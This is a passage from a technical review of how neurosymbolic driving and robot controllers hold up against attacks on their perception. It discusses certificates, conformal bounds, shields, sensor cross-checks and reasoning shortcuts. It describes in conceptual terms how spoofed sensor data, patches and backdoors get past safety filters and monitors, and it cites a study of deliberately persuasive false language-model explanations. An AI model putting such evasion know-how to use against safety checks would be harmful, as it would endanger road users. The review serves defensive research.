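CARE, a system by Zhang, Li and colleagues, provides the clearest measurements of what knowledge adds. It combines a main classifier with detectors for attributes such as "furry" or "octagon", and connects them with rules such as "a panda is furry". Computing the logic exactly would be too slow, so another neural network approximates it, which makes the final step harder to inspect than a short driving rule. Smoothing covers the whole system, including this approximation.

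The table compares the certified accuracy of CARE with the best alternative at one limit for each task.

| Task | Limit on the change | Best alternative | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | Radius 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | Radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 German road signs | Radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 altered features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

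For the PDF files, the paper's summary reports a rise from 22.6% to 54.5%. Its full results also include a single network that learned the same extra labels but used no rules, and this network reached 53.8%. The extra labels therefore explain nearly all of the improvement on that task. On animals and words, this network did far worse than CARE, so the labels alone do not explain those gains.

Redundancy probably explains much of the difference between tasks. The animal version has 113 extra detectors and 1,590 rules, so an attacker disguising a dolphin as a panda would also have to fool the detectors for flippers, tough skin and many other attributes. With no extra detectors, ordinary smoothing certified 22.8% of the animal pictures at a radius of 2.0. This rose to 29.2% with ten extra detectors, 49.0% with 50, and 61.0% with all 113. In the word task, any three letters are enough to identify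 the word. The road-sign version has only 20 extra detectors and 58 rules, and started from much higher accuracy.

Road sign recognition, the closest of these tasks to driving, benefited little. At a radius of 1.2, the largest tested for this task, CARE certified 51.9% of the signs and the best alternative certified 51.6%. A red light offers even less redundancy than a road sign.

### How do these limits compare with real attacks?

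An ordinary camera stores brightness in whole grey levels. If pixel values in the driving test ran from 0 to 1, one grey level is about four times the largest change that Manginas and colleagues tested. In that case, unless the software resizes the picture first, any two different pictures from the camera differ by more than their limits allow. Attack studies allow far larger changes, such as 0.11, or 28 grey levels, in Chen and Zhao's strongest pixel attack.

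The radii from smoothing are larger but still small compared with the changes that can occur in a street scene. If each colour channel runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.7. That exceeds the largest radius for CARE's road signs, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. Turning a square of five by five pixels from black to white is a change of about 8.7. The radius of 2.0 for animals covers turning slightly more than one pixel from black to white, or a change of 1.3 grey levels spread evenly over the whole photograph.

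Physical attackers do not keep to limits like these. An altered stop sign can change every pixel of the sign by many grey levels, and flashing emergency lights can brighten large parts of a frame at night. A limit on pixel changes has no meaning for LiDAR, so a certificate there would have to allow for false or missing points. Sato and colleagues placed about a thousand false points in front of a moving car.

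A patch certificate models a physical attack more closely. It covers any change the attacker makes within an area of limited size. One method is to classify many narrow strips of the picture separately and count the votes. For example, a picture 100 columns wide can be divided into 100 overlapping strips, each ten columns wide, with strips at the right edge continuing on the left. A patch five columns wide can touch at most 14 of them. In the worst case, all 14 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 28. A result of 65 to 35 therefore cannot change, whatever the patch shows, but a result of 60 to 40 has no certificate. ConceptGuard's vote over groups of concepts follows the same logic.

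CARE's result for PDF files is also of this type, because the attacker may change any seven of 3,514 features in any way. Its results for pictures, like those of Manginas and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, limit the size of the change but not its area.

Patch certificates suit images where the evidence is spread out, but are harder to obtain for a small object in a large scene. A distant traffic light may occupy only a few pixels, so most strips do not contain it and cannot vote for it. As the car approaches, the light grows in the image, but a patch fixed to the scene grows too and can exceed the size the proof covers. A proof for one frame also does not cover a whole drive.

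If the patch covers the traffic light completely, no vote over the rest of the picture can detect it, because the same picture could come from a street without one. The controller would need evidence from outside the patch, such as a map or a second camera, and the proof would also have to assume a limit on what the attacker can do to that evidence.

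## What protection is possible while the controller runs?

Certificates for single images don't cover most physical attacks, so a controller must cope with some false symbols. A false symbol doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because a later frame or another sensor may correct it in time. The goal is therefore to keep the whole system safe even when some symbols are false.

### Turning past errors into a bound

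Kang and colleagues used conformal prediction to produce sets of possible road signs. The same technique can limit how far a detector's reading is from the truth. Suppose engineers record 99 test drives and note the largest perception error in each. If a new drive is like the earlier ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at most 5%. For N recorded drives and an accepted failure rate α,

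bound = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest recorded error,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, combine such a bound with a proof about the controller. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a picture. A second network chooses the thrust from that estimate and the car's true velocity, which a single picture does not show.

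The proof covers every possible drive at once. If the car is between −0.51 and −0.49 and the error bound is 0.05 (an invented figure), the controller may receive any position from −0.56 to −0.44. The software calculates every thrust that could result, then every position the car could reach, and repeats this for 90 steps. If the error bound is large, these ranges grow too wide to be useful.

Perception errors in Mountain Car depend heavily on where the car is, so Waite and colleagues divided the track into regions and gave each its own error bound. They simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They used 500 of the remaining runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the bounds. With seven regions and an overall failure rate of 5%, each region may fail in only 0.7% of runs, so its bound is the tenth-largest of the 1,500 recorded errors.

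With seven regions, the widest range of possible positions was 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, which sets a bound for each moment instead of each region, gave 0.225. A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), reports 0.177 for a better-tuned version of the earlier method, so the seven-region range is about a third narrower instead of about half. In the follow-up's test runs, perception errors stayed within the seven-region bounds 95.2% of the time; the intended rate was 95%.

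The follow-up also covers a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR. This system is closer to a neurosymbolic controller because a simple rule sets the steering to full lock one way if the estimated error is positive and the other way if it is negative. If the range of possible errors includes zero, the proof has to cover both directions, just as it would have to cover both branches of a cut-off. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep at most 300. They proved, with 95% confidence, that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The best result from the earlier method was 19.99 cm. The calculation took about 212 hours. Allowing only 25 branches cut this to 49 hours but reduced the proven distance to 9 cm.

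### When new errors are unlike old ones

The guarantee relies on a proof about the controller that holds for every error within the bound, including errors an attacker chooses. But the bound itself is only a statistical claim, which assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. If the recorded runs included no attacks, the 95% figure does not apply to a run under attack. If an attacker causes an error larger than the bound, the proof is still valid but does not cover that error.

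Waite and colleagues tested a change in conditions by training the perception network on pictures with varying contrast, then blurring the pictures in the simulated runs. The bounds still held, but the runs used to set them contained the same blur. The method can therefore handle conditions that the network was not trained on, provided that engineers record its errors under those conditions when setting the bounds.

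Conditions can also change without an attacker. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the changes that can invalidate a guarantee. Replacing the controller can also invalidate it, because the new controller takes the system into states that the old one rarely visited. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore updates the controller in stages and limits how much the error of its learned model of motion can grow at each stage. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) widens its error bounds when one robot nears the edge of another's camera view, where errors are known to be larger. All these methods rely on some knowledge of how errors change, and an attacker has no reason to cause only errors that fit it.

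### Does a sturdier detector make the whole system safer?

If attackers can exceed a bound based on past errors, engineers could instead make the detector harder to disturb. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that this could strengthen safety proofs for the whole system. ("ℓp" refers to limits on the size of a change to the input.)

Mangal and colleagues infer that improving robustness could directly improve the safety of camera-guided systems. They reason from observations in earlier research that more accurate perception can lead to stronger safety guarantees for these systems, and that detectors trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on pictures where no small change can alter their answer.

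The second observation offers only limited support. Clear pictures may be both easier to recognise and harder to disturb, in which case making the detector steadier on difficult pictures would not make it recognise them correctly. Robust training can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the bird concepts in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in theory, as long as pictures from different classes are far enough apart.

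They also describe how a system could use certificates while it runs. It would try to certify each picture as it arrives, accept the detector's answer if the certification succeeds, and otherwise output "don't know". If an attacker has altered the picture within the limit, the original is within the same distance of the altered version, so a successful certificate proves that the detector would have given the same answer for the original.

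The controller has to certify each picture within a fraction of a second. Mangal and colleagues note that leading methods could take five minutes per picture on a network not trained for certification, so they recommend building certification into the training. The certificates would also have to cover larger pixel changes. At the largest change Manginas and colleagues tested on dashcam footage, no frame had a certificate, so a car's controller using this scheme would have returned "don't know" for every frame.

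### Shields

A shield is a separate safety layer that blocks or replaces the main controller's unsafe actions. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built one from two learned parts. A classifier predicts whether the current state will lead to an accident, and a backup policy takes over when the classifier predicts one. The backup policy is designed only for safety, and the original controller operates the rest of the time.

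The tests covered 20 trained controllers in simulation, including those for walking robots, lines of cars and an F-16 fighter jet. The shield's success rate against the attacks ranged from 82.6% for one four-legged robot to 100% for the cars, a helicopter and a pendulum. For the F-16, it was 96.4%.

These attacks moved the machine, as a bump in the ground or turbulence might. The sensors still reported its real state, so the shield had correct information about the danger. The results do not show what would have happened if the attacker had falsified that information.

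More recent shields offer stronger guarantees, but mostly against other kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield blocks every unsafe policy even when the effects of actions are not fully known, assuming the agent observes the state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts an action only if a backup policy could still return the system to a known safe region within a set number of steps. It allows for random noise in the observations, which is a milder threat than an attacker who chooses them.

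### When the shield reads the same false state

Suppose a shield blocks acceleration whenever there is a red light or a car in front. If the shield and the controller use the same detector, a false "no red light" symbol makes both fail. The shield helps if the controller makes a bad decision from true symbols, but not if the symbols are false.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested an ordinary safety filter on a real drone. The filter was supposed to keep the drone inside a square with six-metre sides by changing any command that would take it out. The researchers falsified one position reading in four different ways, and in three of the four cases the drone left the square while the filter was running.

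The improved filter uses two readings of the drone's position and two of its velocity in each horizontal direction, eight in all. It assumes that at most one reading is false, and that it could be any of them. So it leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the other seven fit a single recent flight path, allowing for some noise. Each combination that fits gives a plausible state, and the filter permits only commands that are safe for every plausible state. If one state puts the drone two metres from the boundary and another puts it half a metre away, the drone has to fly as if it were half a metre away.

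This filter restored safety in all four cases, though in one the drone kept further from part of the boundary than necessary. The test was easier than real conditions because the second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the two agreed exactly until the researchers falsified one. Separate sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, and one false satellite signal could make both position readings false, which the filter's guarantee does not cover.

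*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) works out which states remain possible when an all-knowing attacker has falsified too many sensors for the system to identify its true state. Sometimes no command is safe for every possible state, because one might put the drone at the left boundary and another at the right. Tan and colleagues warn that some attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does, and their guarantee assumes that the filter can always find a safe command. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to systems with more complicated motion.

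*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) applies the same principle to a controller whose neural detector uses one camera. Conformal prediction turns each picture into a set of possible states, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the set contains both "red light" and "no red light", for example, the car may not accelerate.

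The shield was tested on a simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. The detector chooses among 15 combinations of position and heading, and the robot can go left, right or straight. Compared with an ordinary shield that relies on the detector's single best answer, the new shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it sometimes left the robot with no permitted action, which the ordinary shield never did. When the new shield's sets of possible states were designed to contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

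The formal guarantees are limited. Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the shield accepts for each action. The proof assumes perfect perception, a safe start and no stuck states, and they leave a similar guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. At their strictest setting, λ is 0.1, so the bound over 30 steps is 96%. The actual risk may be far lower, but the proof doesn't establish that.

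The 95% also applies to each picture, whereas Waite and colleagues' bounds cover a whole run. If errors were independent, the chance that all 30 sets contained the true state would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. And if an attack makes the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence, the set may contain only "no red light", in which case the shield would not guard against a red light.

### Comparing one sensor with another

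A false report can also contradict what another sensor detects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that the attacked sensor can dominate the merged result, so merging the reports may not expose the false one. A cross-check has to compare the reports before the system merges them.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, propose a comparison based on symbols. Their example attack makes a vehicle appear nearer or farther away in the LiDAR data while keeping it in the same part of the camera image. A camera detector draws a flat box around the vehicle without measuring its distance, so the camera and LiDAR detections still match. In their analysis, the false position could be more than 40 metres from the true one while the boxes overlapped by more than 90%.

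The system builds a scene graph for each sensor, which is a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "van in front of truck". A general-purpose vision-language model infers these relations from the camera image, while geometric rules calculate them from the positions measured by LiDAR. The system would first check each graph against physics and common sense, then compare the two graphs. In a simulated driving scene, the attack moved a van in the LiDAR data, and its relation to a truck no longer matched the camera's graph.

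The example shows that relations between objects can expose an error that separate boxes don't reveal. But Hallyburton and Pajic present it as a feasibility study. They describe one simulated scene in detail and don't report detection or false-alarm rates for the proposed check. The vision-language model can also make mistakes, and each would look like an attack. On an emptier road there are fewer relations to compare, and a lone vehicle has none with other vehicles.

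*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar checks at several levels. Combined sensor measurements should agree to within 0.1 metres, detected objects should fit the road layout, and pedestrians and vehicles should not occupy the same space. Such rules need exceptions, since a person leaning into a parked car could break the last one. The paper's early results cover how well scene graphs from videos match written specifications, and do not include attacks.

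### Comparing one moment with the next

Real objects move continuously, so a car that suddenly appears in the road is suspicious. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced the idea of checking for this continuity across LiDAR frames, where earlier defences had examined each frame alone. *ADoPT* (2023) compares frames at the level of individual LiDAR points. For false objects that appear in a single frame, it reports a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than earlier methods.

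Longer attacks are harder to detect this way. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR attacks, keeps each false vehicle in place for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, because existing attacks can last that long. After the first frame, the false vehicle is consistent with the frames before it. *ADoPT* suggests removing the false points as soon as the system detects them, so that the next frame is compared with a clean one. But if the check misses the false vehicle in the first frame, it compares later frames with a history that includes that vehicle.

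*ADoPT* leaves attacks that hide objects to future work. An object that vanishes may really have gone behind a truck, and if the attack begins before the car first detects the object, there is no earlier detection to compare against. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that hiding an object has to work almost continuously and at close range to cause a collision. The attacks most likely to cause a collision therefore also leave the fewest detections for a comparison over time to use.

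### Which attackers does each measure address?

An attacker may alter the scene, the sensor signal, the image, the symbol or the training data. Protective measures differ in which of these attacks they can handle.

| Measure | Attacks it can address | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal perception bound | Any attack whose errors stay within the bound | Larger errors, whatever the attacker touches |
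| Certificate for each incoming picture | Image changes within the stated limit | Larger changes to the image, scene or signal; edited symbols; poisoned training data |
| Ordinary shield | None of the five, though it can correct bad actions and physical disturbances | Any attack that falsifies the state it reads |
| Conformal shield | Scene, signal or image attacks that leave the true state in the set | Attacks that make the detector confidently wrong; edited symbols |
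| Filter using all plausible states | One false reading, through the signal or the software | Several false readings at once |
| Comparison between sensors | An attack on one sensor's signal or image | A change to the scene that misleads both sensors |
| Comparison over time | Brief false objects in the sensor signal | Lasting false objects and objects hidden from the start |

None of these measures reliably protects against poisoned training data. A backdoor can stay inactive while engineers record errors and set bounds. Comparing sensors may expose the backdoor's effect if only one of the detectors has it.

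An attacker who can edit symbols also gains a great deal by making the edit after the last check, because the controller then acts on a false symbol that was never checked. The drone filter worked against data falsified inside the software because it received the false reading together with seven true ones.

### The price of caution

Each measure can leave the system without a trustworthy symbol or a permitted action. Tan and colleagues' drone then commands zero velocity, which is reasonable because it can hover. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, going straight, halting or alerting a human operator, but do not test any of these. In their model, the run ends if the robot gets stuck.

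Frequent checks also produce many false alarms. A check that examines ten frames per second and wrongly raises an alarm on one frame in a thousand produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if they were independent, but real errors often last for several frames, as they did when emergency lights disturbed the car detectors. An attacker who can keep up a contradiction for three seconds, as in *ATLAS*, would also produce three alarms in a row. Waiting for the third alarm would also delay the car's response by 0.2 seconds, in which it covers 3.3 metres at 60 km/h.

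Attackers who want to stop a car can exploit this caution, since making two sensors disagree may be enough, even if neither reports an obstacle. The damage is greater if many vehicles react the same way at once, as Waymo's did when they sent confirmation requests during the power cut.

A car can slow down instead of stopping when its sensors disagree. Slowing shortens its braking distance and gives it time for more readings, while still letting it make progress if the alarm was false. The car also needs a rule for when to speed up again. Without one, a brief false alarm can leave it waiting forever on a clear road, as faults in Apollo and Autoware have done.

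## Does a readable policy give a false sense of security?

Sensor checks and cautious fallback rules cost money and slow a car down, so a company will add them only if it believes it needs them. Readable rules may weaken that belief, because a system people can inspect seems safer than one they can't. Three objections to this confidence are that checking the rules doesn't check the facts they use, that a symbol may not mean what its name suggests, and that attackers can read the rules too.

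### A valid conclusion from a false fact

An auditor can prove that a car's program brakes whenever the symbol "red light" is true, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the light is red and the detector outputs "false". In those cases, an auditor who checks only the reasoning in the log will find nothing wrong.

Even so, the log helps an investigator find the cause. "No red light, no car in front, therefore drive on" contains two claims that anyone with the video can check. If a single network had turned the image directly into a driving command, the investigator would know that the car failed to brake, but it would be much harder to find out whether the network had missed the light or had detected it and responded wrongly.

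*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a diagnosis. In its system, a general-purpose Google model extracts symbols from pictures of simple objects, and a program uses the symbols to answer questions. When asked what a green cylinder was made of, the system wrongly answered "rubber". The symbols showed that the model had misread the material and that the program was not at fault. If the model had answered directly, there would have been no symbols to inspect, and any reasoning it wrote out might not have matched how it reached the answer.

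This kind of check requires evidence that the attacker has not also falsified. TCAS II, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision if one threatens, shows what can happen without such evidence. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the first working radio attacks on it in *On a Collision Course*, after earlier attempts had failed. On a certified aircraft test system, they made false aircraft appear on a collision course, which triggered avoidance instructions. They also took full control of the collision-avoidance display.

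The EU and the US require TCAS on nearly all aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg or carry more than 19 passengers. Longo and colleagues describe it as the last line of defence against mid-air collisions. It has greatly improved safety since the 1980s, but its designers did not have security in mind. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) released an advisory on TCAS II in January 2025, five months after the paper by Longo and colleagues appeared.

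TCAS builds its picture of the surrounding traffic from radio signals rather than a neural network, so it is not a neurosymbolic controller, but the attack exploits the same weakness. An instruction to avoid an approaching aircraft is correct if the aircraft exists, so the attacker doesn't need to find a fault in the avoidance rules. The display shows the supposed threat, much as a log would, but it relies on the same false signals. Pilots would need another source, such as air traffic control or the view from the cockpit, to expose the error.

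### When "red light" means something else

An investigator who checks a log against a video assumes that "red light" in the log stands for a red light. Reasoning shortcuts make that assumption unreliable, because the system reaches correct answers from symbols whose meanings don't match their names.

Marconato and colleagues explain the problem with handwritten digits. A network has to read pairs of digits, but its training data contain only the sums. A picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5 make 9, and a 2 and a 3 make 5. The network can get both sums right in more than one way:

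| Picture | Intended reading | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut reads the first pair as 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and the second as 4 and 1, which add up to 5. Both sums are right, although all four digits are wrong. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training data, and only one of them is correct.

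More data can solve this particular problem. If the network also learns that two 5s make 10, it has to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. Learning that a 5 and a 3 make 8 then settles the other two digits too.

More data of the same kind can't solve the problem for a driving rule such as "red light or pedestrian means stop". There are four possible situations, and three of them call for stopping: a red light, a pedestrian, or both. In each of these three, the network could report any of the three stopping combinations and the car would still stop. On a clear road, it has to report that neither is there. Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the number of readings that produce only correct actions. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same action, that action contributes a factor of M^M. For this rule, the result is

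1¹ × 3³ = 27,

of which 26 are shortcuts. A third reason to stop would raise the total to 7⁷, or 823,543. These numbers assume that the network is flexible enough to learn any reading and that the training data already include every situation. An accuracy test on the car's actions can't tell the correct reading from the others.

A symbol with the wrong meaning does little harm while the rules stay the same, apart from putting false reasons in the log. It becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the detector with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its detector reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on with people in the road. Similarly, a formal proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true does not protect real pedestrians if the symbol means something else.

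Agents that follow a reward machine can have shortcuts too. In one task that Marconato and colleagues describe, an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. The pickaxe and the gem can come in either order, so a network that swaps their names still earns the full reward. Researchers counted such shortcuts in tasks commonly used for this kind of learning and found an extremely high number. The swaps did not harm performance within a single task, but they can cause errors when an agent reuses the symbols in another.

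### What prevents shortcuts?

Shortcuts arise when the rules give the same answer for different combinations of symbols and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong combination. The training data and objective determine how many shortcuts remain possible.

A rule that gives a different answer for every combination of symbols prevents shortcuts if the training data cover every answer. For example, if two symbols are each 0 or 1, the rule "twice the first plus the second" gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations. Driving rules can rarely work like this, because a car has few actions and many possible reasons for each.

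Marconato and colleagues review ten remedies. The table lists six of them.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols in the training pictures | The network learns directly which pictures contain a red light | Labels are expensive, and in the worst case every combination needs them |
| Add rules | For example, a rule that a light can't be red and green at once makes it harder to confuse pedestrians with red lights | Engineers have to find the ambiguity, and some tasks have no suitable extra rule |
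| Train on several tasks at once | A wrong reading that suits one task may fail another | Each task needs its own correct answers, and a useful second task can be hard to find |
| Give a few labelled examples of each symbol | The network compares new pictures with the examples | Pictures of the same thing have to look alike to the network |
| Make the network rebuild the picture from its symbols | A symbol that merges different objects makes this difficult | It is impractical for street scenes and can miss swapped names |
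| Process each object separately | The network can't mix up the properties of different objects | Something has to locate each object first |

Adding a second task can still leave more than one reading that gives all the right answers. Marconato and colleagues suggest training the digit reader on products as well as sums, and state that only the intended reading then fits. But for their two pairs of digits, swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same goes for 2 and 3. The second task therefore reduces the 60 possible readings to four, and the network needs further examples to rule out the three wrong ones.

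Researchers have tested four of the ten remedies, including labels for the symbols and a few labelled examples of each, on dashcam pictures. None of the four eliminated every shortcut. The other six have not been tested on that task.

If some shortcuts remain, the system can still indicate which symbols are unreliable. BEARS trains several detectors and encourages them to find different readings that all give correct actions. One detector might report pedestrians as red lights, while another reports red lights as pedestrians. Their average is uncertain about both symbols but confident about "green light", on which they agree. Five to ten detectors were enough in practice. Without such a method, neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even in symbols with the wrong meaning. Engineers can also use the uncertainty to choose which symbols to label first, which reduces the amount of labelling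 needed. But BEARS addresses ambiguity in the rules, and its detectors could still agree on a false symbol if an attack fooled all of them.

### Wrong symbols that make a program work

The rules discussed so far have been correct but ambiguous. If a program is flawed, a network trained through it may have to output false symbols to get the right answer. Stein and colleagues use the term "symbol hallucination" for both cases.

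Stein and colleagues compared two ways of supplying a program with symbols. One was a network trained through the program using only the final answers. The other was the general-purpose Google model, which received instructions but no training for the task. They then checked how often the trained network's symbols were correct on questions that it got right and the general model got wrong.

| Task | Share with correct symbols |
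|---|---|
| Work out family relationships from a text | 0% |
| Answer questions about pictures of simple objects | 14% |
| Identify a plant from a leaf | 16% |

In one of the family stories, the general model extracted the right facts, but the program could not derive an answer from them. The trained network produced a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program gave the right answer.

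Stein and colleagues asked people to judge the symbols that the trained network assigned to the leaves. They judged its description of the leaf's edge wrong in 59% of cases and of the shape wrong in 60%. People hardly agreed with one another about texture, which suggests that nobody can reliably judge it from these pictures. A log that lists "smooth texture" as a reason would therefore be readable but almost impossible to check.

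These percentages cover only questions the general model failed, so they are not the overall rate of false symbols. But they show that the trained network's advantage on those questions seldom came from perceiving the scene more accurately.

Stein and colleagues recommend using general-purpose models to extract symbols because these models don't learn their symbols from one program. In their tests, they were more accurate on family relationships and simple objects but less accurate on leaves and two arithmetic tasks. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Marconato and colleagues caution that such models can also fail to recognise basic visual concepts.

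### Attackers can read the rules too

An attacker can learn from readable rules which symbols to falsify and, as Corallo and colleagues' backdoor experiments showed, which wrong answers the rules allow. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) similarly argue in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can design a more effective attack by learning from explanations which features matter most to a model.

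A company might conclude that it should keep its rules secret. The best available measurements of how much secrecy helps concern hiding whether a model has a defence, rather than hiding its rules. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first published in November 2025, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether it helps an attacker to know if the target is defended against adversarial perturbations. They tested nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some with defences and some without. The attacker had no access to the target and developed each perturbation on a substitute model.

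The next table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the target's error rate. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes. The defended substitute is the one with medium robustness.

| Target | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
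| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

On average, attacks worked better when the substitute matched the target, so an attacker gains from knowing which kind of model the defender uses. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much revealing this hurts the defender. In one case on ImageNet, a defender who announces a defended model has an error rate of 36.41% under attack. A defender who says nothing can lower this by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%, by using an undefended model about 22% of the time, because the attacker can't match both kinds at once.

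Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, disclosure left the defender between 0.02 and 1.04 points worse off in 11 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. The calculation could not have shown a benefit from disclosure, because it requires a defender who discloses to commit to one kind of model.

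These losses are small, and they come from an attacker knowing the defence. Fenaux and colleagues did not study readable rules, so their figures don't measure how much an attacker gains from reading a controller's program.

Security engineers have long avoided relying on secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Fenaux and colleagues accept that security should not depend on obscurity alone, but add that obscurity often helps. Their ImageNet example is compatible with the principle because, by a standard result in game theory, the defender could announce the 22% and lose nothing, as long as the attacker doesn't know which model is in use at a given moment.

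Keeping a driving controller's policy secret would hide little about its most important rules, since everyone knows that cars should stop at red lights. Secrecy could hide less obvious details, such as the size of a safety margin, but it would also hide them from friendly researchers. PlanFuzz's developers, for example, needed the planners' code to explain the flaws they found. A controller that is safe only while its rules are secret would also become unsafe as soon as someone worked them out by watching the car.

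### Do people trust what they can read?

All three objections concern the system, but whether readable reasons give people a false sense of security is a psychological question, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results.

The strongest evidence of misplaced trust comes from *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of language model answers with more than 200 participants. Some answers were correct and had ordinary explanations, while others were wrong and had explanations designed to persuade. The imagined attacker can change only how the explanation presents the answer, not the question or the answer itself. The researchers varied the explanations' type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

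Participants reported trusting the wrong answers almost as much as the correct ones. The most effective false explanations resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. People were more vulnerable on medium and hard tasks, and more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most susceptible. Fan and colleagues also found that trust in each answer depended mainly on its own explanation, although trust gradually fell when participants repeatedly noticed false explanations.

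Nobody writes a controller's log to persuade, and the rules it lists did produce the action. But the log's tone is neutral and its reasoning orderly even when its first fact is false. Vadillo and colleagues argue that explanations make new deceptions possible, such as convincing an expert that a wrong classification is right. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no test with people.

Other experiments found that explanations can help people catch mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI suggested routes through mazes, and some went through a wall. Some explanations highlighted the point where this happened, while others stopped there. In a study with 286 participants, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious.

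A log entry such as "no red light" does not make a mistake obvious in this way, because the reader can't see the light. Showing the matching video frame beside each logged fact would work more like the highlighted mazes.

Two studies tested concept bottleneck models, whose named concepts resemble a controller's symbols. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which the model's final answer was correct but up to two of the six displayed concepts could be wrong. It compared two versions of the AI support. In one, each wrong concept multiplied a participant's odds of following the correct answer by 0.72. If a hypothetical 80% of people would follow an answer with no wrong concepts, about 74% would follow it with one and 67% with two. In the other version, wrong concepts made almost no difference.

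People can become suspicious when they see a false concept, but this depends on the kind of support they receive. In these cases, suspicion made their decisions worse because the model's answer was right. The evidence is also tentative, since the analysis was exploratory, the difference between the versions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the errors were accidental.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people could change the concepts a model had detected. Lay participants made more changes when the model was inaccurate, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. About half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the rest were made for other reasons. The experts reported giving little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own judgement, so the concepts did not give them a false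 sense of security.

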